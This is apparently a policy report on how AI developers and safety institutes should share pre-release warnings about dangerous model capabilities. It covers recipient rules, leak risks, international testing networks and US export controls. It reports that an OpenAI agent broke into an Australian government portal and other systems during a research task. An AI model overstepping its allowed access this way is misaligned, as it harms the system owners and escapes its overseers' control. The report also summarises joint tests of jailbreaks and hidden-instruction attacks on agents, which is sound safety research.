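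Another option is for the developer to warn every country where it trains models, sells them or employs staff. Governments could enforce this rule more easily than the others, because the developer must already obey those countries' laws. These countries also have reasons to want a warning, since one that hosts a data centre may need to protect it from spies and saboteurs, and one with many customers may see misuse early. But a company that sells an online service could have to warn nearly every country, while a start-up with a dangerous model and no customers would have almost nobody to warn. The rule would also miss some countries at risk, because criminals can use a model against a hospital in a country where nobody can buy it. And a developer could shorten its list by pulling out of small markets.

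Warning every affected state is the fairest rule, because it informs the countries that could be harmed, and their officials know the local systems. But the developer often can't tell who is affected. A model that is good at finding software flaws threatens every country that uses computers, including rival states, and the developer seldom knows which hospitals run which programs. It may also have no contact in an affected country and no way to judge whether an official there can keep a secret. The rule becomes more practical once the developer knows which product is vulnerable, because the product's maker should know where its customers are.

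Finally, a developer could send its warning to a single hub, an office that sorts the warning and passes it to the governments that need it. The developer would write one report and would not have to work out which governments are affected. Mulani and Whittlestone favoured a single recipient within the British government partly because companies that face the same request from several bodies may share less information, and share it less carefully. They also suggested that the parties agree beforehand on how widely each piece of information may be shared. Their model was the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colour labels that CISA uses to tell recipients whether they may pass something on.

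A hub is risky because every country depends on it. If it is slow or short of staff, they all wait. Its files would also be an obvious target for spies. If the hub belongs to the home government, other countries are in much the same position as if the developer had warned only that government, except that they may have a promise that the warning will be passed on.

### An invented case

Suppose a developer has its headquarters in country A, trains its models in country B and sells them in country C. It has testing agreements with A and C. Its tests show that a new model can find and exploit flaws in a patient records system that hospitals use in country D, where the developer has no customers, staff or data centre.

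| Rule | Whom the developer tells | How D could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Home government only | A | A passes the warning on |
| Governments with a testing agreement | A and C | A or C passes it on |
| Countries where it trains, sells or has staff | A, B and C | A, B or C passes it on |
| Every affected state | D | Directly, if the developer knows that D's hospitals use the system |
| One hub | The hub | The hub knows that D is exposed and has a contact there |

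The three rules that depend on a country's ties to the developer all leave out D. Warning B and C adds two more governments that could leak the warning, and neither can tell D's hospitals what to do. The affected-state rule, taken literally, leaves out A, whose security services are in the best position to stop someone from stealing the model. In practice, a developer following that rule would also have to warn its home government.

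How much D loses by not being warned depends on who makes the records system. A large maker would send the hospitals a fix. If the maker is a small firm in D that has gone out of business, no fix will come. D's health ministry would then have to order the hospitals to disconnect the system from the internet and go back to paper for a while, because neither the developer nor country A could give that order.

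The model could also find flaws in the software of countries E and F, which the developer hasn't thought to test. The developer can give D a specific warning because it has looked at D's system. It can only tell the others that such a model exists and that they should install updates quickly, and it could say that in public.

### The risk of telling one more government

Any government that receives a warning could leak it through a spy, a careless email or an official who talks to a journalist. Suppose that each recipient leaks with probability p, independently of the others. All n recipients then keep the secret with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 2%, that chance is 18% for ten recipients, 42% for 27 (the number of countries in the EU) and 98% for all 193 members of the United Nations.

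These figures are only illustrative, because nobody has measured how often governments leak AI warnings. The result also depends on the period that p covers. If 2% were each government's monthly risk, and ten governments had to keep a secret for six months, the chance of a leak would be about 70%.

The formula shows why a developer might want a short list, but it leaves out the benefit of warning people. A better test is whether, for each state, the expected defensive gain from warning it exceeds the probability that it leaks multiplied by the harm a leak would do. If so, the developer should add that state to the list. Suppose a leak of the full warning about the hospital system would cause $500 million of damage, because attackers would learn where to look before hospitals had made repairs. The table applies the test to three imaginary states.

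| State | Chance that it leaks | Expected harm from a leak | Expected defensive gain | Add it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many exposed hospitals, secure cyber agency | 2% | $10 million | $40 million | Yes |
| Many exposed hospitals, insecure cyber agency | 10% | $50 million | $40 million | No |
| Few exposed hospitals, secure cyber agency | 2% | $10 million | $1 million | No |

The test slightly overstates the risk of warning another government when many already know, because someone else may already have leaked the warning. If ten governments know, and each leaks with probability 2%, telling an eleventh raises the overall chance of a leak by about 1.6 percentage points instead of 2. The developer can also be the source of a leak, as Anthropic was when news of Mythos first got out through its own publishing system. The more likely the developer is to leak, the less extra risk comes from telling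 a government.

The test also leaves out a drawback of warning more governments, which is that each one might investigate, sue or restrict sales. Mulani and Whittlestone worry that if reporting a danger brings trouble, companies will stop running the evaluations that reveal dangers. They suggest that governments commit in advance to how they will use the information, and perhaps protect companies from some legal liability.

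The assumption that recipients leak independently is also wrong in several ways, and the errors don't all point in the same direction:

- Recipients may share a weakness. If a developer sends its warning to 27 governments through one online portal, a single break-in exposes all 27 copies. In the extreme case, where either everyone leaks or nobody does, the chance of a leak with 27 recipients is still 2%, so the formula gives a figure that is far too high.
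- Recipients pass things on. If each of the 27 governments briefs two other bodies that are just as likely to leak, 81 recipients have the warning, and the chance of a leak rises to 81%.
- Long lists make people careless. When only two governments know a secret, each can guess who leaked it. When 27 know, the culprit can hope to stay hidden, so p itself may rise with n.
- Spies choose their targets. A foreign intelligence service will look for the least secure recipient, so one badly protected ministry can matter more than twenty well-protected ones.

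### Matching the detail to the recipient

The amount of detail in a warning affects both the damage it would prevent and the harm a leak would do. The state with many exposed hospitals and an insecure agency failed the test above, but the developer could leave out the description of the flaws and say only that hospitals should take the records system off the internet until an update arrives. Suppose this shorter notice would still prevent $25 million of damage, and a leak of it would do $50 million of harm. With a 10% chance of a leak, the expected harm is $5 million, so the developer should send the notice.

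Which governments to warn also depends on timing. As hospitals install the repair, a leak does less harm, so a state that fails the test on the first day may pass it three weeks later, though waiting leaves that state less time to prepare.

In the invented case, the developer would give A the full test results, and C's institute might get them too if the developer wanted a second opinion. D would get the name of the records system and instructions for protecting it. B would only need to know that its data centre held something worth stealing. Other countries could learn that such models now exist from a public notice, as they did from AISI's published results in December 2026. For a biological capability, the developer would warn far fewer governments.

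Kolt and colleagues also match information to recipients, but they sort it by subject. Only governments would receive details of how a company builds and trains its models. Test results, dangerous capabilities and safeguards would also go to other developers and independent experts, who can help reduce the risk. To discourage free-riding, only developers that contributed information would receive any. This rule makes sense among companies, but among governments it would shut out D, which has no AI industry and nothing to offer in exchange.

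Their proposal also suggests sending cyber warnings to cyber agencies and biological warnings to biosecurity agencies. A developer that has decided to warn a country still has to find the right person there, which OpenAI did not do in Australia's case.

### OpenAI's late notice to Australia

In September 2026, OpenAI notified Australia that one of its agents, a model that works through a task by itself, had broken into a government website. This is a real example of a developer telling an affected state, but it was an incident report, not an early warning of a capability. OpenAI knew whose website it was, so the affected state was much easier to identify than in the case of the hospitals in D.

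Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and took public and non-public data.

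OpenAI discovered the Medicare break-in while reviewing billions of past test and training runs. The discovery came after the revelation that its agents had also hacked the US technology firm Hugging Face, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed an address where the public can report security problems. OpenAI explained in the email that a model had found a way to run commands on the server without a password, and that it had found no evidence that the model had reached patient records. It offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

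Nobody at Services Australia noticed the email for almost 36 hours, until staff made their daily check of the inbox. After the weekend, the agency's cyber team confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the incident nine days after the email arrived. The news reached the prime minister's office roughly 38 days after OpenAI's internal record, with 29 of those days spent at OpenAI and nine at Services Australia.

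Australia's delay had a lot to do with where OpenAI sent the message. The email described a flaw in a server, and Services Australia handled it like any flaw reported by a stranger. But the email was also evidence that an unreleased model, given an ordinary research task, would break into a government system. Services Australia could repair the server, but the national cyber and AI officials who could ask OpenAI what else its agents had done in Australia had to wait for another agency to tell them. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), which cites the Guardian, the agent had also got into three other systems in June.

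Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, saying, "Our response here was not good enough." Members asked why OpenAI had not gone straight to ministers. In KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon said his colleagues had seen the break-in as a technical matter and had wanted to contact their technical counterparts, but he agreed that they should have told ministers. He also said that OpenAI had been trying to work out its own standard for voluntary notices and would support mandatory disclosure because it would set clear expectations.

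Kwon said that OpenAI would now notify the affected party even before it fully understood an incident, having learned that it is "better to inform, even with partial information". It had also begun to monitor models in real time during training, with an alarm that goes off if they misuse the internet. When an agent hacked a New South Wales government system the week before the hearing, the company told the state within 48 hours.

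Early notice of a break-in does little harm, because the victim can check its own server. This lesson is harder to apply to capabilities. A government that receives a half-tested claim about a dangerous model usually can't check it, and officials would start ignoring warnings after several false alarms. Companies may also have different motives in the two cases. A break-in embarrasses the developer, which is a reason to delay, while news of a powerful model can be good publicity. The 29 days are therefore weak evidence of how long OpenAI would take to warn a government about a capability. The nine days are better evidence about capability warnings, since a message about a dangerous model could sit in the same inbox.

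### What Australia has proposed since

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese commissioned a rapid review in September, and on 10 November the government published the review's 18 recommendations but not its findings. In the announcement, the government called OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate", although Albanese described the incident as minor in terms of personal privacy.

One recommendation asks the Australian government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny. Press coverage made this sound like a settled duty. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reported that companies would have to tell the government immediately when their models went rogue. Other recommendations ask officials to explore legal protection for companies that report incidents and near misses, and a criminal offence for developers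 that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model from doing harm. The government accepted all 18 recommendations. It also plans a new AI safety regulator with the power to impose significant penalties, and intends to bring a bill to parliament in 2027.

The proposals would do more for incident reports than for early warnings. Two of the six obligations the government is considering would require companies to notify it rapidly of incidents, including break-ins like the one in June, and to let independent evaluators test their models. Unless the final law goes further, the government would learn about a dangerous capability only from the evaluators or from the safety documents that companies would have to publish. The recommendation on safety reporting is broad enough to cover capabilities, but its examples are misbehaving models and cyber incidents.

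The duties would apply to frontier AI companies operating in Australia, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), a law firm's summary of the proposals. Australia was an affected state in June, but its proposed rule depends on where a company does business. This is understandable, because a parliament has little power over a foreign company with no customers, staff or property in the country. The rule would cover OpenAI, but it would not help a country in D's position, whose hospitals are at risk from the model of a company that has never operated there.

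A parliamentary committee went into more detail in a final report with 46 recommendations, none of which changes the law by itself. It called for clear deadlines for reporting incidents, and for evaluators to work inside labs with much the same access as employees. To address the worry that reporting invites punishment, it proposed that regulators could not use a company's mandatory report to penalise it, but could still investigate independently and impose penalties based on what they found. For labs that train their models abroad, the committee suggested meeting the same requirements through the network of AI safety institutes, so Australia would depend partly on what other countries' testers learned and were willing to share.

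## What do national AI safety institutes tell each other before a release?

Relying on the network of AI safety institutes, as the Australian committee suggested, would help Australia only if the institutes tell each other what they find. They share a lot about how to test models and have tested several models together after release. There is much less evidence that they share information about unreleased models. The clearest cases involve only the American and British institutes, and in those cases the developer had given both access.

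### What the members promised

The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) is the text of a declaration that ten countries and the EU made at a summit on 21 May 2024. It lists steps that their cooperation "may include", such as monitoring harms and incidents, building tests together, promoting good research security, and sharing information about models, "including their capabilities, limitations, and risks as appropriate". The words "may" and "as appropriate" leave each government free to share nothing. The statement ends with an ambition to create an international network, but it sets no deadlines and names no office that would receive a warning.

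The international network of AI safety institutes has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The US government confirmed Kenya as the final member in September 2024, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), by the Washington think tank CSIS. Germany and Italy signed in Seoul but did not get seats of their own. Germany takes part only through the EU, although its BSI is the one European cyber agency that confirmed talks with Anthropic about Mythos.

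The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as its first chair. In the Network's mission statement (2024), the members described themselves as technical organisations and chose four priorities: research, good practice in testing, common ways of interpreting test results, and "global inclusion and information sharing". The last could have led to a warning system, but the members set no rule about what to share or when.

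The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024) is the document that comes closest to early warning. The members agreed that developers and evaluators should assess risks before and after a system's release, and that assessments should be as transparent as possible. They also agreed that anyone handling sensitive information should take account of "safety, privacy, and commercial considerations", and that each member would keep its flexibility. A member could therefore withhold a finding to protect a company's trade secrets without breaching the statement. None of the network's founding documents obliges a member to warn another.

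On the same day, the United States assigned its most sensitive testing to a new national taskforce. According to *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, from NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, the taskforce would test advanced models for nuclear, chemical, biological, cyber and conventional military capabilities. Its members came from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the National Security Agency and other US bodies. Its purposes included keeping America's lead in AI and stopping adversaries from misusing American technology. The capabilities most likely to call for a warning were therefore assigned to a group with no foreign members, while the Network started with subjects such as synthetic images and testing in several languages.

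In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to a new focus on the science of measurement. Britain became the Network Coordinator, a role that involves leading work on shared methods. The announcement does not give the coordinator power to ask another member for its test results.

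### Testing together

The members have run three joint testing exercises.

| Results published | What they tested | Models | Members taking part |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | General academic knowledge, answers that invent facts, and ability in several languages | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | Led by the United States, Britain and Singapore |
| From February 2025 | Whether safeguards work in ten languages | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | All except the United States |
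| July 2025 | Whether AI agents leak private data or help with fraud, in nine languages; agents' hacking skills | Unnamed; a mix of open and closed models | All except the United States |

The second exercise tested whether a model that refuses a harmful request in English also refuses it in other languages, such as Kiswahili or Telugu. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the exercise, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institutes translated over 6,000 prompts about violent and non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to trick the model past its safeguards. Singapore ran the tests. A third model graded the answers, and people who spoke each language checked the grades.

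Safeguards were slightly weaker in other languages, with results within about 10 to 15 per cent of those in English. Safeguards were weakest against attempts to trick the model. In several languages, including Cantonese and Malay, the models sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions anyway. An institute that tests only in English would miss this, which is a good reason for countries to pool their language skills. Most of the results came from a single run, so small differences between languages may be chance.

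The third exercise tested agents, which can use tools such as email or a web browser. For the fraud and data-leak tests, *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports results for two models on 156 tasks in each language. Some tasks were openly criminal. Others were harmless but had a malicious instruction hidden in a file or web page the agent would read. In a third group, an unclear request could lead the agent to send private information to the wrong person. The larger model passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one about 23%.

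Not all the failures behind these rates involved dangerous behavior. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or, on an unclear task, could not use the tools. Some failures came from faulty translations of the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. The models that graded the agents were also unreliable. AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that one disagreed with human graders about 23% of the time and the other about 28%, and that they were usually more lenient than the humans.

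Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the hacking tests, which used two public sets of tasks. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) links their publication to a Network meeting in Vancouver in July 2025. The three institutes varied the settings to see how the results changed. One model did worse as they raised the "temperature", which controls how random its answers are, while the other barely changed. Doubling the limit on how much text an agent could process from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes. The models ran into faults in the test machines on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so the scores may have been too low.

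This matters for warnings, though the exercise was not about them. If AISI told Japan that a model had solved 30% of a set of hacking tasks, Japanese officials would need to know how long the model was allowed to work, how many attempts it had and whether the test machines worked properly. AISI gave Mythos Preview 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the basic limit in the joint exercise. Two institutes could therefore test the same model honestly and disagree about whether it was dangerous. Agreeing on methods beforehand can save time when a real warning comes.

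None of the exercises appears to have included an unreleased model. Anyone could already download Llama 3.1, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and the two models in the hacking tests were open-source. The closed model in the fraud tests is unnamed, but it was probably on the market too, because the report compares its languages with those its developer had described. The participants said that their main aim was to improve testing and that the scores were secondary.

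### Agreeing on methods

In February 2026 the Network published its members' agreed principles for good testing. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight, including that evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, state their uncertainty and make the main findings clear to non-specialists. These principles would make a warning easier to use, but they do not cover who should receive it.

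The members had discussed that too, but they and industry had not agreed on questions including "What information should be shared, and what should not?" As with a level 3 warning, a full account of the methods could help attackers as well as colleagues. The members thought this was less of a problem for ordinary capabilities.

They met again in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a machine learning conference. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the meeting and a paper in which Canada's institute tried to answer the open question. The Canadians favoured as much transparency as possible, with exceptions. They said evaluators should publish a test's purpose and method, but hold back test questions about cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and any methods they found for bypassing safeguards. Publishing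 test questions can also spoil the test, because developers may end up training models on them.

This is a sensible rule for public reports. It would let every government learn that a model had a dangerous skill, and roughly how the testers knew. But the public usually hears about a model when it comes out, and it is hard to decide what one institute may tell another in an early warning some weeks before that. The paper's distinction could still help, since an institute might privately send a few partners a fuller version.

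The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first best-practice document at about the same time. It is for third-party evaluators, who test models for businesses and governments, and it covers only tests that a computer grades. It advises evaluators to keep full records, including the model version, the settings and whether the safeguards were on. It also recommends tuning their methods on one part of the test questions and reporting results from the rest, typically 20% to 30%.

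The document leaves out much of the work that would normally support a serious warning, including tests of agents, attempts to break safeguards, outside expert assessments, and studies of whether a model helps people do something dangerous. It also does not explain how to interpret results. These were reasonable choices for a first guide aimed at new evaluators, and the members planned to work on agents next. After Seoul, they published a plan to produce more best practice of this kind. It did not include a shared channel for warnings, and no earlier Network document had created one.

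The Mythos case suggests that membership in the Network guaranteed little. Britain was coordinating the Network when AISI tested the model in April 2026, but the EU's AI Office, a fellow member, would not say that month whether it also had access. AISI may have briefed the AI Office privately, but the Network's rules did not require it to, so any briefing depended on the relationship between the two offices.

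### American and British tests before release

The United Kingdom and the United States, which set up the first institutes, signed a memorandum of understanding on close cooperation in April 2024. *AI Safety Institutes*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, describes plans to exchange staff and to share sets of tests and information about models' risks and capabilities. The joint testing planned at that stage was on models the public could already use.

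That autumn, Anthropic let both institutes test an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October 2024, and OpenAI let them test o1 before its release on 5 December. The institutes tested biological, cyber and software development capabilities. In the Sonnet tests, known tricks got past the safeguards in most cases. The o1 tests showed progress in cyber tasks, especially those involving cryptography. The institutes gave their findings to the developers before each release and then published joint reports.

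These are the best-documented cases of two governments working together on findings about models that were not yet public. Other governments had to wait for the joint reports, unless someone told them privately. The Sonnet report came out on 19 November, 28 days after the model's release, and the o1 report on 18 December, 13 days after. The delay probably did little harm, since neither report described a danger that called for emergency repairs. With a model like Mythos, the same timetable would have given the other eight members no lead time.

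The joint tests also did not require either institute to break a confidence, because each developer had given both access. The 2024 cases therefore show that two institutes can pool their work when a developer agrees. They are much weaker evidence that an institute will share a confidential finding with one that has no access, as would have happened if only the British institute had received o1 and had then described its abilities to the American one.

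By 2026 the American and British institutes had both changed their names, the American one to CAISI, but they still worked together. They wrote a joint paper on how to examine test logs, which the Network's best-practice document recommends. Their joint test of Kimi K3 didn't need its Chinese developer's consent, because the model is open-weight. Narayan's October remarks about AISI's work with the US government do not show whether AISI and CAISI exchanged results before the newest models came out. The American request a month earlier to delay AISI's access suggests the arrangement was under strain.

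Other bilateral partnerships were mostly about building expertise. CSIS lists British agreements with Canada and France, and an American dialogue with the EU's AI Office on developing evaluation tools. Britain's agreement with Canada included sharing computing power for safety research. These partnerships could make a future warning easier to understand, but an agreement to share computing power does not commit either government to share findings about an unreleased model.

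### Who has to agree before a result can travel

An institute normally gets an unreleased model because the developer chooses to provide it. In 2024 CSIS quoted Elizabeth Kelly, the head of the US institute, as saying that the institute had commitments from all the leading developers to work with it on tests. *AI Safety Institutes* notes that the EU's AI Office has legal guarantees of broad access to models, which puts it in a stronger position. Elsewhere, officials have to keep a developer's trust to see its next model.

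That trust usually depends on an agreement about access and confidentiality. The developer lets named testers use the model for a limited time, and the testers promise to protect what they learn, which can include how the model works, its release date and the test results. Unless the agreement says otherwise, a government would need the developer's consent to share this information with a foreign government, even if both belong to the Network. The terms vary, and outsiders rarely see them in full.

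Governments also restrict what institutes can share. An institute that uses secret intelligence to design a test, or finds something that affects national security, may have to classify the result. Intelligence services also generally follow a rule that a country may not pass on another country's secret information without its permission. If CAISI gave AISI a classified finding, AISI would need US permission to share it with Japan.

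Suppose AISI tests an American company's unreleased model and finds that the model can break into the control software of a type of water pump. Japanese water companies use the same pumps. AISI first has to check whether its agreement lets it tell Japan. If not, it asks the developer, which may need to consult its lawyers and perhaps the US government. If AISI used classified American information in the test, it also needs approval from Washington. Once AISI sends the warning, the Japanese institute has to find the officials responsible for water. If each of the four steps took two weeks, they would use up eight weeks, about half of a four-month lead time.

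The simplest remedy would be for AISI to ask the developer for consent before the test, when nobody is in a hurry. The access agreement could let AISI tell a list of named institutes that a danger exists and how to protect against it. AISI would still need specific permission to share the detailed results or the methods that drew out the dangerous capability. The agreement could also set a deadline for the developer's reply, after which AISI could send the shorter notice. A company might well accept this more readily than an open-ended right to share, since it would know who could receive what. The clause could not override government secrecy rules, so the institutes would have to agree on those separately.

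### Would companies stop cooperating?

Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) wrote *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, just before the San Francisco meeting. They saw clear benefits in sharing test results. Institutes would avoid repeating one another's work, and those without access to a model would still learn about its risks. They also saw two drawbacks. Companies might be less willing to give access voluntarily if they knew that institutes would share the results, and governments might not want to share findings that touched on national security, such as a model's skill at cyberattacks.

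They also worried that some details could help another country build more powerful systems. An institute might reasonably withhold a model's architecture or the techniques it used to draw out the model's abilities. Institutes can share other information with very little risk, such as how they were set up, which models they think need testing, what software they use and what counts as an AI incident. Most of what the Network has since published is this kind of low-risk information, which is probably why its members were able to agree.

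The worry about companies is plausible because an institute that loses access to models can be left with nothing to share. If AISI told nine other members about each finding and two large developers stopped cooperating as a result, Britain and the other members would all learn about fewer models. A developer that spoke freely to AISI might not want the information to reach the EU's AI Office, which is also a regulator, and could ask AISI not to share it with the office.

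The evidence from 2026 suggests that the problem is more the timing and detail of sharing than sharing itself. AISI published results on Mythos Preview in April and on two OpenAI models in December, and developers continued to work with it, so they could evidently accept public reports of how well their models attacked a practice network. Sending other institutes a similar summary two or three weeks earlier would reveal less to the world than the public report does. The main added risk to the company would be a leak about an unannounced product. Sharing a list of unpatched flaws or a description of how the model works would be much more serious.

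AISI may also have few pre-release findings to share. By The Decoder's count in spring 2026, it had tested only three models before their public launch. It tested the others after launch, when its findings could add to what was publicly known but could no longer give advance warning. A rule about sharing pre-release results would matter in few cases, but those could be the most dangerous ones.

### Tiers, intelligence partners and a clearing house

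Adan and her co-authors suggested three ways to reduce the risks. The first was to give members different levels of access. Countries with established institutes would be core members. They would vote, lead working groups and use all the Network's shared resources, and in return they would need strong cybersecurity. Countries new to AI safety work would be associate members, with access to some resources and no vote. Companies, universities and other governments could join particular projects as observers.

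Tiers would let the Network grow without sending sensitive material to every member, and they would give countries a reason to improve their security. But, like a warning list based on testing agreements, they favour countries with capable institutes over countries exposed to the danger. Kenya might struggle to meet the security standard for full membership but still need to know that its water pumps were vulnerable. A country's tier could determine whether it sees the test results, but any exposed country should get instructions for protecting itself. Adan's group discussed tiers mainly as a way to share resources and make decisions, so this distinction between test results and protective instructions would have to be added.

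The second idea was to restrict the most sensitive work to institutes whose governments already share intelligence and have secure systems. Adan and colleagues applied this to methods for testing national security risks, which often involve classified information. Four Network members, Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States, belong to the Five Eyes alliance and could start sharing quickly because they have long experience of handling each other's secrets. Other members also have intelligence ties, but these vary from pair to pair. Requiring Five Eyes membership would exclude the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea.

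Limiting the full finding to a few governments would be easier to justify for biological findings, which few governments could use, than for cyber ones. Four intelligence partners could examine the full finding and agree on a version that the other six governments could safely receive. Unless they committed to producing that version, the arrangement would mostly improve the defences of countries that already had good access.

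The third proposal was a clearing house, a body that would receive information from institutes and pass it on securely. Adan's group compared it to the Financial Action Task Force's role in cooperation against financial crime. The task force sets international standards against money laundering, but national financial intelligence units, which collect reports of suspicious payments, exchange information over a secure system that belongs to a separate organisation, the Egmont Group. An AI clearing house could use similar technology and copy the rule that a unit must ask permission before passing on another unit's information.

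Banks have to report suspicious payments by law, so a financial intelligence unit has information to share and keeps receiving more after sharing it. Most AI institutes, by contrast, depend on companies that can refuse to provide information. A secure system would protect a warning in transit, and agreed formats would save time, but neither would give an institute the right to send one. The Network could build the channel first and use it for incident definitions and ordinary test results, so that it is ready if governments later secure a legal right to pre-release information or developers agree to let institutes share warnings.

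### American interests in the Network

CAISI has been open about why it takes part in the Network. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that CAISI wants practices that promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". It will continue to argue in the Network for US interests and good measurement science. This language is blunter than the 2024 mission statement, but even before the first meeting, CSIS had advised the United States to use the Network to shape safety practices that would mostly affect American companies, and to get a say in how the EU developed its rules.

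Like any government agency, CAISI will look after its own country's interests, and these will often favour a warning. US forces and companies depend on power, water and telephone systems in Japan and Britain, and an attack on a shared software product can spread to American networks. CAISI could also use early findings to persuade allies to test in the way it prefers. But American interests may weigh against a warning when officials think a capability is useful to their own intelligence services, or fear that a report to Brussels will bring regulatory trouble for an American developer. Under the Network's texts, CAISI could stay silent in both cases.

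This affects all three IAPS proposals, because most leading developers are American and the US institute would be among the main suppliers of warnings. The institute would have a vote in the top tier and a place among the intelligence partners, and Adan's group expected it to hold a permanent seat in the Network's secretariat. American support would make any of the schemes far more useful. Without it, a clearing house in London could distribute what AISI had learned, as long as AISI still had access to the models and the developers' consent.

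CAISI's predecessor helped lead the first joint exercise, and CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting in December 2025 and contributed to the principles that came out of it. But the United States is not on the published lists of participants in the second and third exercises. It has been more involved in writing common methods, which are much easier to share than findings about an American company's next model.

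## Can a developer's home government keep a warning from other states?

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AISI until US agencies had tested them. Both measures concerned access to the models, and on the public evidence neither stopped anyone from telling another government what the models could do. But control over access gives the home government considerable influence over what its allies know, because allies without access must rely on someone else's tests.

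### The order of 12 June

The two models were Fable 5, which Anthropic sold to the general public, and Mythos 5, its strongest cyber model, which it reserved for approved organisations. On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordering it not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The Commerce Department backed the order with a threat of criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, to be sure of complying.

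Lutnick's letter did not explain the danger in detail. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials believed they had learned of a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or get past the safeguards that stop it from helping with hacking. Anthropic had seen a demonstration and did not consider it serious. The model had found a few minor flaws that were already known, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. The company said if the government recalled every model with such a narrow weakness, no leading developer could release anything new. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

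Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, and the government published no evidence that others could use to check the company's account. Fatimah (2026), in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*, reports that officials worried more broadly that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries could misuse such systems.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, with which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The department had mostly used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to named Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Lutnick cited a rule about military intelligence users in countries including Russia, China and Venezuela,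 but he also applied it to people from other countries, such as Britain, and to people with no link to military intelligence. He also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

It is doubtful whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. US rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a user's question releases no technology, because the user never sees the model's weights or source code. The Commerce Department has classified cloud computing as a service outside these rules. It could reply that a foreign company can send a model huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers, a practice called distillation, which Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories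 of using. The essay responds that the rules already exempt compiled software from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it. One customer sued on 23 June, but Commerce dropped the licence requirement a week later, which removed the most urgent reason for a court to settle the matter.

### Who lost access, and for how long

About 200 organisations had access to the older Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, and some kept it. Two American firms, Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, confirmed that they could still use the model. According to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, Anthropic had not explained how it was deciding who could keep access.

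ENISA, by contrast, lost the access to the model that Anthropic had promised it at the end of May. Before the order, the two sides had arranged to meet in San Francisco on 18 June (Landauro, *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic on Thursday, EU Commission says*, 2026). ENISA learned on a Friday, apparently 19 June, that it would no longer get the model, and the European Commission then had to take the matter up with the White House. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, had already protested that Europe was "not a security risk" (Xinhua, *EU official says Europe not security risk after US AI access cut*, 2026).

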